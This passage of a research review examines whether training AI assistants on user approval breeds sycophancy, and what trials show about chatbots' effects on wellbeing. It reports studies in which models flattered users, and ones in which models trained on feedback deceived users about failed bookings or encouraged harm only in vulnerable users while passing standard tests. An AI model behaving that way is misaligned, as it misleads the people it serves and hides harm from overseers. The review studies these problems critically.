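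The experiments could have missed a larger effect for three reasons. The participants were adults, so we don't know whether engagement ranking is worse for a 13-year-old. The experiments lasted months at most, while an algorithm may shape whom people follow over years. And they changed only the participants' feeds, so they couldn't measure any harm that ranking causes by changing what people post. A platform could test most of this by giving whole towns or schools a feed ranked by considered preferences, on phones as well as computers, and measuring wellbeing for a year or more. Outside researchers can't change a phone app's ranking on that scale without the company's help.

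## Whether training on approval produces flattery

The main worry about training assistants on approval is that they will learn to flatter people. This would happen if raters prefer agreeable answers and training makes agreeing a habit. Researchers have studied both conditions, and in April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that became too flattering in much this way.

### What raters prefer

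*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all long since replaced. The assistants praised an argument or a poem more if the user claimed to like it. When a user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often backed down. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

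To see whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers examined 15,000 of the human choices that Anthropic used in training. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters favored truthful answers too.

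The researchers also wrote replies to 266 popular misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception to a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the error, but for the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the endorsement 45% of the time. Human raters showed a similar pattern. This was a severe test, because each endorsement was the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts and the raters couldn't look anything up. But the raters were judging replies to somebody else's misconception, and people may be less receptive to corrections of their own.

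Early work did little to separate flattery from agreement with a user who is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a Meta study, separated the two in three large collections of human choices. A language model graded how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The last two columns give the share of cases in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

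| Collection | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public site for comparing models | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Raters' overall preference for agreement is weak, and it is often strongest where the user deserves agreement. Yet people on Chatbot Arena clearly favored answers that agreed with bad moral claims, while the Community Alignment annotators slightly favored answers that resisted them. Those annotators also gave lower ratings to answers that agreed with users' unsupported claims about themselves. So a company's raters may favor flattery or penalize it, depending on who they are and what they are judging.

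Many requests for advice have no correct answer to check against. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested whether models would side with both people in the same conflict. It used 1,591 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, all of them cases where commenters had sided with the person who posted. GPT-4o retold each story from the other person's side, and 11 models judged both versions. On average, the models told both people that they were not in the wrong in 48% of conflicts.

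A judge who cleared 70% of narrators without reading their stories would reach about the same figure, so the models strongly favored whoever was telling the story. Part of this bias may come from the retelling, if GPT-4o made the guilty party sound more reasonable. The rate ranged from 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for a small Llama model.

Cheng and colleagues found that existing preference data modestly favors such behavior. When raters chose between answers to requests for advice, 38% of the preferred answers validated the user's feelings, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. Preferred answers were no more likely than rejected ones to accept the user's framing of the problem. Yet the models accepted it in 88% of general requests for advice, compared with 60% for people who answered the same requests. Raters' choices don't easily explain that difference, so some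 of what looks like flattery probably has other causes, such as the text that models learn from before anyone rates their answers.

### How training enlarges a small preference

A preference of a few percentage points may seem too weak to matter. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically how training can enlarge it. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Here r is the answer's score from the reward model, and β is larger when the penalty for moving away from the starting model is weaker. If answers that agree with a user's mistake all score Δ more than answers that correct it, then:

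odds of agreeing after training = odds of agreeing before × e^(βΔ)

If raters choose the agreeing answer 56% of the time, about the largest effect that Sharma and colleagues found for a single feature, the usual formula for fitting a reward model makes Δ the natural logarithm of 56/44, or 0.24. If the starting model agrees with the mistake 20% of the time, training with β = 4 raises this to 40%, and β = 10 raises it to 74%. If raters instead preferred the correction by the same margin, training with β = 10 would cut agreement to 2%. A slight preference among raters can therefore determine whether training strengthens honesty or flattery.

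Real scores vary more than in this example, so a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can dominate when β is large, even if agreeing answers score lower on average.

To test whether publicly available reward models score agreement above correction, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated and scored 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on 30 to 40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several new replies and kept the one with the highest score, agreement with the wrong answer rose on those questions but fell on the other 60 to 70%.

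This helps explain why Sharma and colleagues got mixed results when they tracked flattery during optimization. An earlier Claude model was less likely to repeat users' mistakes when the researchers picked the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers, but Claude 2 became more likely to repeat them over its full training. Some flattery was present before this stage of training began.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.24 would hold agreement at 20%. The developer would need software that reliably detects agreement, and agreement is hard to detect when a reply endorses a view by omission or selective emphasis. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer, because that person may hold the false belief. They haven't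 tested this, but if they are right, a thumbs-up from a user is a riskier signal than a choice by a paid rater.

Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily prevent flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 attractive values, chosen because judges who applied them seemed likely to favor flattery. The instructions for "social harmony" were to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, the researchers trained one small Llama model with these instructions and another with instructions that rewarded the opposite value. After 1,000 training steps, models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained to show the opposites. The gap was small given that the values were picked to produce one, but it was still growing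 when training stopped. With 20 values picked at random, the gap went in both directions.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that the model was flattering people. The model also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

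OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed the model's flattery on too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI's fuller account, published on May 2, describes an update that combined several changes, including new uses of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that users' clicks probably contributed because they sometimes favor agreeable answers.

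This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal to see whether the flattery disappeared. The episode is therefore good evidence that a set of training changes that includes user approval can produce flattery, but weaker evidence of how much the approval signal contributed.

The decision to release the model is better documented. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who received the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt "slightly" off, but they mostly objected to its tone and didn't identify flattery as the problem. OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery. It released the model because of the favorable results, despite the testers' concerns, and later said this was "the wrong call".

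Facebook's managers made a similar choice in 2019 when they kept extra weight on the angry emoji after their own data scientists had linked it to misinformation. Both companies relied on a measure of users' reactions even though some employees suspected it was misleading. But Facebook took more than a year to remove the weight, whereas OpenAI withdrew its model within days. OpenAI may have acted faster partly because the flattery was so obvious. If it had increased gradually over several updates, it would have been harder to notice, and users might never have complained.

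OpenAI promised to test for flattery before each release and to block a release over behavior problems even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give long-term satisfaction more weight, let some users try models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. These promises cover the decision to release a model as well as its training, which matters because any set of reward signals will have flaws.

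OpenAI published no figures on whether the flattering version brought people back more often. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) lists questions for policymakers to put to AI companies, including whether they have run A/B tests of how flattery affects retention and paid subscriptions. The results of such tests would show whether companies have a commercial reason to tolerate flattery or whether it eventually drives users away.

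### Chatbots trained on what users do

Some developers have trained chatbots directly on users' behavior. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai, an app for talking with AI characters, did this without asking anybody to compare answers. The company trained a reward model on records of past chats to predict how users would respond to a message. The chatbot then drafted four replies each turn, and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest. The table compares results for the same chatbot with each of three versions of the reward model and without one, in a 30-day test on new users.

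| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

In other tests, larger training sets and different settings lengthened conversations by up to 70%. The method ranks drafts in much the same way that a feed ranks posts. The version that produced the longest conversations was the worst of the three at bringing people back, so a company that measured only length would have chosen the wrong version by its own standards.

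Irvine and colleagues did not check whether the winning replies were more flattering. A user who asks for a different reply may have found the first one dull. The experiment shows that tuning a chatbot for engagement increases engagement, but not which changes in its replies cause the increase.

Meta's work on "Love" reactions shows the behavior more clearly. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* reports a live test of three versions of the Meta AI assistant. All three were trained for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3), and they differed only in the weight on predicted Love reactions.

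| Weight on Love | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The model became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, and the model trained with the highest weight learned to say goodbye whether or not the chat was over. Even the model with the lower weight answered one greeting by wishing the user a wonderful day. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes marked down appropriate refusals.

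Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart, so the 28% increase amounts to roughly 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. That increase came with a one-sixth drop in the model's helpfulness score. The developers concluded that the lower weight struck a better balance.

Training the assistant to earn love reactions made it end conversations and ask about half as many follow-up questions, while training for engagement should do the opposite. Approval and engagement are different targets, and an assistant tuned to one may do badly on the other. Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship advice and companionship, where users can most easily mistake a warm tone for good help.

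### Flattery aimed at a few users

Carroll and Dragan, who had worked with Russell on simulated feeds, later helped run a similar experiment on chatbots, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained small open models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users discussed a temptation such as drug use with a chatbot acting as a therapist. In another, a chatbot tried to book a trip and the booking software failed.

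When all the simulated users rewarded validation, the AI therapist learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence. The booking assistant learned to report that failed bookings had succeeded. The researchers then made only 2% of the therapist's users reward harmful advice. The model learned to recognize those users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful ideas, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

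Such behavior would be hard to see in averages. A tester who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language found no difference between the targeted model and the original. A company that relied on those tests and on average ratings would probably have approved the targeted model.

The obvious remedies had limited success. Even drawing 75% of the training data from safety datasets hardly reduced harmful behavior, though it improved scores on the standard tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but not always. For example, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of traveling instead.

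The researchers simulated all the users and programmed them to reward harm, so the experiment can't show how often real people do so, or whether their ratings would be consistent enough for a model to learn from. It does show a danger that training on paid raters' judgments largely avoids. A user's messages give the model a good deal of information about what that user wants to hear, whereas the model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer.

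### Reducing flattery

Developers can at least partly train flattery out of a model. Cheng and colleagues retrained a small Llama model on pairs of answers in which the better one validated the user only where human commenters had done so. When commenters had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the original model validated the writer 58 percentage points more often than people did. After retraining, it did so 3 points less often than people. The same method failed to make the model question users' assumptions.

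Simple instructions worked badly. When the researchers told GPT-4o to be less validating where appropriate, it became more validating towards people in the wrong. When they gave it a similar instruction about framing, it challenged almost everyone who asked for general advice but accepted nearly all the doubtful assumptions in another set of messages. Correcting flattery is difficult because the right amount of agreement depends on the case, and a model that contradicts people who are right is no improvement.

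Reducing one kind of flattery may not reduce another. OpenAI presented GPT-5 as less sycophantic, and the model sided with both parties in 22% of the Reddit conflicts, compared with 40% for GPT-4o. But it went along with about 95% of users' doubtful assumptions, such as that a partner didn't care about them, which was the worst score of the 11 models.

### How the models of 2026 score

In the broadest recent comparison, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to draw out undeserved agreement, each from an invented user with a particular history. When the models had no information about the user, their rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with Claude models near the low end.

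Companies commonly use people's preferences in training, so such a wide range is evidence against the idea that approval training inevitably produces flattery. The range fits the view that the outcome depends on which preferences companies collect and what else they reward. The rates don't measure how often flattery occurs in ordinary use, because the messages were written to provoke it. Models released since then may also score differently.

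The models gave in more often to users who seemed closed to other views (34% on average) than to users who seemed open to them (14%). A person who is sure of a mistaken belief is therefore less likely to be corrected than one who already has doubts.

Personalization usually increased inappropriate agreement. When the researchers put a one-paragraph description of the user just before the message, it rose in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, an older and smaller model. A description of somebody else had little effect, and a long unrelated conversation about science and mathematics lowered agreement by 1.5 points.

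Models may infer the views of invented users more easily than those of real ones. Zewe's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes a study by researchers at MIT and Penn State in which 38 people used a chatbot in their daily lives for two weeks, sending about 90 messages each. The researchers then compared five models' responses with and without those conversations. The history made four of the five more agreeable, and a condensed profile of the user had the largest effect. The models echoed a user's political views more only when the conversations revealed them, and users said the models understood those views about half the time.

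This flattery appears after training, when an assistant reads its stored profile of the user. A developer could reduce it without collecting new ratings by withholding the profile when the user asks for a factual check or an honest opinion.

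## Whether agreeable chatbots leave users worse off

A chatbot that flatters people doesn't necessarily harm them. Somebody who receives undeserved praise for a poem may simply enjoy it. Researchers have to study people as well as models to find out whether users end up worse off, and have run randomized trials lasting from one conversation to four weeks. In one of the latest, they paid regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, much as Allcott and Gentzkow had paid people to leave Facebook.

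### Taking the user's side

Myra Cheng, who led the ELEPHANT tests of whether models side with both people in a conflict, has also studied how such support affects users. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first compared 11 models with people and found that the models affirmed users' actions about 50% more than people did. This appears to mean percentage points, because on general requests for advice, people endorsed what the writer had done 39% of the time and the models' average was 47 points higher. The models' rates exclude replies without a clear verdict, and the typical model gave a clear verdict on fewer than a third of the requests.

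The models also judged the writer not at fault in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where commenters had blamed the writer. Guessing would give almost the same result, so this figure doesn't show whether the models were flattering the writers or judging poorly. The ELEPHANT tests are better evidence of bias.

The researchers then ran two experiments on people. In the first, 804 participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts and read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit commenters who had blamed them. In the second, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o, instructed to either support or oppose them. The table shows how answers differed after the supportive version.

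| | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Rating of the AI's response | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +13% | +13% |

The last two rows make this the result closest to the criticism of social media, that feeds maximize a reaction that rises even as users' lives get worse. A company that chose between the two versions by asking for ratings, or by predicting who would return, would pick the one that left people less willing to repair a relationship. Finding only that a chatbot makes people lonelier would not establish the same problem, because ratings might fall too, and the company would then have a warning.

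But the experiments don't show that the supportive version left users worse off, because Cheng and colleagues did not measure wellbeing. A missing apology is most likely to hurt the friend who was owed it. In the second experiment, the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, and nobody had established that the participants were at fault. The opposing version treated whatever the user had done as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the gap between the two versions could come from a harsh chatbot pushing blameless people to apologize.

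*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison, between an AI that agreed with the user and a neutral one that laid out several perspectives. In a study of 1,099 people, one conversation with the agreeable AI did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This suggests that a good part of Cheng's result came from comparing the agreeable chatbot with one that opposed the user.

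Stated intentions also don't always predict behavior. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. They preferred an AI's advice to a person's, but neither changed what they did with the money.

### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues ran five main studies with 3,075 people in total. In the longest, they assigned 1,364 Americans to an agreeable AI, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no AI. Those given an AI talked to it 12 times over three weeks about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which users might be making a mistake, so that agreeing with them could do harm.

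People who used the agreeable AI were less satisfied with their social lives afterward than people who used the neutral one, scoring 5.51 instead of 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 SD. They spent just as much time with others, but they came to feel almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people they knew, and became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family.

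The evidence of harm is weaker than that summary suggests. Social satisfaction was an exploratory measure. The agreeable AI made no detectable difference to three of the four primary outcomes: feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility and an inflated view of oneself. It didn't affect mood over the three weeks either.

In another of the studies, 500 people tried all three kinds of AI without labels and chose one to continue with. Nearly 55% picked the agreeable one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They said it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. If companies let users choose a personality, as some do, many would therefore end up with the agreeable version. But about 45% chose a different one, so giving everybody the agreeable version would override the preference of a large minority.

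### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure an activity gives, from wanting, the urge to repeat it. A gambler may keep playing long after they stop enjoying it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether chatbots that seek a relationship with the user cause wanting and liking to diverge.

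Researchers trained an adjustment to the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, that made it warmer, more emotional and more likely to talk about itself. By applying the adjustment at different strengths, or in reverse, they produced five versions ranging from cold and formal to intensely friendly. They then assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

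After the first conversation, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had come to find the cold versions more engaging. They didn't find the warm versions any more helpful. Yet their desire for the warm versions grew. Users of the warm versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and this gap widened over the month. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future, by about 6 points.

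This is a direct warning about approval optimization because developers usually collect preferences after a single exchange, and in this trial, preferences after the first conversation overstated the lasting appeal of warmth almost threefold. Asking for ratings after a month would correct much of the error, but measuring whether people want to come back would not, because that desire stayed higher for the warm versions.

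Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by how their ratings changed over time, and 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less. That is below the 28% expected if the two trends were unrelated, since 68% wanted the AI more and 41% liked it less. The comparison between versions of the AI is better evidence. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more developed this pattern. For every 11 people who got a warm version and talked about their emotions, instead of a cold version and politics, about one more did.

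Even so, the warm versions had no detectable effect on participants' emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing (0.00 SD, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). They also had no detectable effect on loneliness or social contact. A month may be too short for harm to develop, but the trial was large enough to detect an effect the size of that from leaving Facebook.

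### Talking about oneself every day

What people discussed mattered slightly more than how friendly the chatbot was. Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned the topic, and people who talked about emotional topics finished the month with emotional health 0.06 SD worse than people who talked about politics. A comparison with participants who had only one conversation suggests that political talk helped and emotional talk had no effect, but that comparison wasn't randomized.

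In a larger French trial, described in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked one group of adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, put the number of participants at 12,365 and reported that the AI group found their conversations pleasant. Yet they became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the control group, and they ate more dinners alone.

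With so many participants, even a small harm would be statistically significant. The researchers' *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026) estimated that a sample of 8,000 could detect effects of about 0.06 SD. The plan also described how the conversations could do harm, either by making people dwell on their problems or by taking the place of friends. The extra dinners eaten alone fit the second explanation. Dwelling on problems doesn't require a flattering chatbot, or any chatbot, since brooding in a diary every day for a month might have a similar effect.

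The participants also talked to an AI because researchers asked them to, and many would never have done so otherwise. The trial is therefore better evidence about recommending chatbots to the public as a cure for loneliness than about people who seek one out.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier trial by MIT and OpenAI in which all 981 participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Personal topics left people slightly lonelier than free choice did, in line with the British and French results, but also slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

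People spent the most time with the engaging voice, at 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. For a given amount of use, its users were a little less lonely and less dependent than text users. This counts against the idea that holding attention is what harms users, but the comparison leaves out any harm from the extra minutes that the voice encouraged.

The trial's best-known finding is that heavier users were lonelier, socialized less and depended more on the chatbot. But the amount of use wasn't randomized, since participants chose how far to exceed the five minutes. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose month went badly could have used ChatGPT more because of it.

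### Who turns to a chatbot for company

Heavy and intimate users already differ from other users before they start using chatbots. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analyzed more than three million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. In Kirk's sample, a third of British adults had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, but only 4% did so daily.

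The most detailed study looks at users of Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use the app, 237 of whom shared their chats. Only 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51% described their chatbot using terms like "friend" or "romantic partner".

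People who used the app mainly for companionship had lower wellbeing than other users, and the gap was larger among those who used it intensively or disclosed more about themselves. Confiding in other people usually goes with closeness and better wellbeing, so Zhang and colleagues suggest that confiding in a chatbot may not bring the same benefits. A simpler explanation, which the chats support, is that people with the worst troubles had the most to disclose. Of the conversations in which users revealed the most, 61% involved emotional distress and 18% suicidal thoughts.

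Users with fewer friends and relatives to rely on were also more likely to seek companionship from the app. In a model that accounted for how many such friends and relatives users had, the estimated gap in wellbeing was −0.22 instead of −0.48, but the two models also differed in other ways. More intensive use of the app in general was associated with higher wellbeing.

Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* goes beyond this evidence because its headline implies causation, which a single survey cannot establish. The article also links intensive use to poor wellbeing among people with small social networks, but the paper's coefficients imply that intensive use went with higher wellbeing in this group, and more strongly than among people with many friends.

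Studies that follow users over time help a little in judging whether chatbots leave them worse off. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) describes a second survey of Character.AI users about a year after the first. Those who stayed socially involved with their chatbots had lower wellbeing, a link explained mainly by seeing other people less in person. But only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered again, and a person who loses friends for other reasons may both feel worse and chat more. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness* describes other research in which chatbot use and loneliness each seemed to influence the other. In one analysis, though, using chatbots more did not predict a later fall in social connection, and the researchers urged caution.

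### Where chatbots help

The best evidence of benefit comes from short trials, several of them reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). According to Knowledge at Wharton, 15 minutes with a friendly, empathetic chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. A helpful chatbot without empathy had a small effect, and a useless one had none. The researchers then had people talk to a companion daily for a week, in an experiment with about 1,100 participants. One of the researchers wrote in To Vima that users' loneliness fell by an average of 16 points on a 100-point scale.

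That is a large drop, but the French trial found the opposite, possibly because the relief is real but brief. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 new university students spent two weeks texting a random fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely. PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness* adds that the chatbot lifted students' moods right after each exchange. Kirk and colleagues similarly found that the warm versions improved mood temporarily, and that this effect shrank over the month.

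Unlike a student with classmates, some lonely people have nobody to text. Nearly 1,000 older adults in New York used a chatbot in a pilot program that reported a decline in loneliness. Such a report is weak evidence without a comparison group, but for a housebound person the realistic alternative may be having no one to talk to. The bioethicist Nancy Berlinger told Fortune that a chatbot can't replace relationships, "but it's not nothing". Fang and colleagues cite research suggesting that chatbots have helped prevent suicide, and Zhang and colleagues note that chatbots designed for therapy can produce good results. Findings about general-purpose chatbots shouldn't be used to judge therapy chatbots.

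People use assistants mostly for practical help rather than company. In one analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages, while practical guidance, information and writing made up 77%. Loneliness scales don't measure the benefit of having a contract explained or a letter written.

### Taking ChatGPT away

The first large trial to withdraw AI assistants from people who already relied on them studied those practical users. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. They randomly assigned some to abstain for 14 days and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages.

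Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group. These participants also saw more people in person and felt better supported. Some asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking ChatGPT. Their working hours did not measurably change, though the trial didn't record how much they got done. The trial also found no significant effect on emotional state or general wellbeing.

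There are several reasons to treat the loneliness result as provisional:

- More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%). The researchers reweighted the data to allow for this and got similar results.
- The result is only moderately unlikely to be chance (p = 0.028), and the plausible range runs from about 0.01 to 0.19 SD.
- Heavier daily users benefited no more than lighter ones, although people who had used ChatGPT for longer did benefit more.
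- Two weeks after the trial, the two-week group was still less lonely and reported using AI much less than the other group. Among those who shared their records, ChatGPT use didn't differ significantly. Participants may have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

If the result holds, assistants do more harm than their defenders expected from a product without advertising, a feed or peers to envy. But flattery doesn't explain the harm. Even a scrupulously honest assistant would save its user from having to ask a colleague, and might do so more often because its answers were better. The trial therefore supports the claim that assistants can displace other people, but not the claim that tuning them for approval causes the displacement.

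### Chatbots and feeds compared

The trials measured different things against different alternatives, so their results can't be averaged.

| Trial | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues, 4 weeks | Warm AI instead of cold | Emotional health 0.00 SD |
| Kirk and colleagues, 4 weeks | Emotional topics instead of politics | Emotional health −0.06 SD |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, 3 weeks | Agreeable AI instead of neutral | Satisfaction with social life −0.20 SD |
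| Zhao and colleagues, 2 weeks | 14 days without AI instead of one | Loneliness −0.10 SD |

Most of these effects are about as modest as the wellbeing gain when an adult leaves one social media platform, which is about 0.04 to 0.1 SD. The largest effect is on one narrow part of life.

Zhao and colleagues modeled their trial on the Facebook experiments and asked the same kind of questions about emotional state, so their results on that outcome are the most comparable. Two weeks after the trial ended, emotional state was 0.076 SD better among people who had given up AI for longer. The published p-value implies a range from about −0.07 to 0.22. Giving up an assistant might therefore have no effect on a person's mood, or it might improve it more than leaving Facebook does. A trial would need to be more than ten times as large to settle this.

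Only two of the four comparisons tested a style of reply that approval training might favor. One found that the style reduced satisfaction with other people, and the other found no effect on emotional health. So far, the evidence that agreeable chatbots change how happy people are is weaker than the evidence that they change what people expect from a conversation and how sure they are of themselves.

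### Delusions, suicides and teenagers

Averages can hide rare but severe harms. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a newspaper report on a suicidal teenager who confided in ChatGPT, a lawsuit that blames Character.AI for another teenager's death, and a study of chat logs in which users spiraled into delusion. Khazanah Research Institute's *AI Companionship I* includes a table of such incidents. Transcripts record when a chatbot has encouraged a delusion or a plan of self-harm, so a handful of them is enough to show that severe harm occurs.

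Transcripts cannot show how often chatbots contribute to suicide, however many are collected. At an assumed rate of 10 suicides per 100,000 people a year, 50,000 of 500 million users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect, and many of them would have talked to one beforehand. If chatbots raised the rate by 1%, they would cause another 500 deaths a year. Nobody could detect that increase, or an equal decrease, by reading the news.

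*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2026) used social media posts to look for wider effects of companion apps. Users wrote more about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts, but also about grief and other people. People may take up a companion app because something has gone wrong in their lives, so these changes are hard to interpret.

The randomized trials provide little evidence against rare harm. If a month with a chatbot triggered a crisis in one person in 10,000, a trial the size of Kirk's would have an 18% chance of including at least one case. Researchers also try to avoid crises. Kirk and colleagues monitored participants throughout, and Cheng and colleagues asked only about fairly minor conflicts.

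The trials also provide almost no evidence about minors, since they recruited adults or university students. Surveys establish that many teenagers use chatbots for more than homework. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a finding that 12% of American teenagers turn to them for personal support. Cheng and colleagues cite another in which 30% had talked to an AI instead of a person about something serious, and Kirk and colleagues mention estimates of companion use as high as 70%. The figures differ partly because the surveys asked about different things, and trying a companion app once is much more common than relying on one.

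Teenagers might be more vulnerable than adults because they are still learning how to handle disagreement with friends, or less vulnerable because they see their friends at school every day. Researchers could hardly justify assigning 14-year-olds a flattering AI companion for a month to find out. They could more easily justify a trial that takes chatbots away from teenagers who already use them, preferably a whole class at a time.

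## What changes when the assistant is far more capable

The chatbots in these trials had only modest effects on their users. Russell and the defenders of assistants disagree about whether greater capability would make the harm worse. The answer may differ by feature of the technology, so the table lists six features separately. A feature strengthens the precedent if it makes an assistant more likely than a feed to leave people worse off while its ratings rise.

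| Factor | What changes | Effect on the precedent | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of optimization | The system finds answers that score higher than any its developers tested | Stronger, if the highest-scoring answers do least good | Proofs, and experiments on small models |
| Power over beliefs | The system can argue with its user | Stronger | Large persuasion trials, though the effects fade |
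| Network effects | The product works without the user's friends | Weaker | Indirect, from studies of social media |
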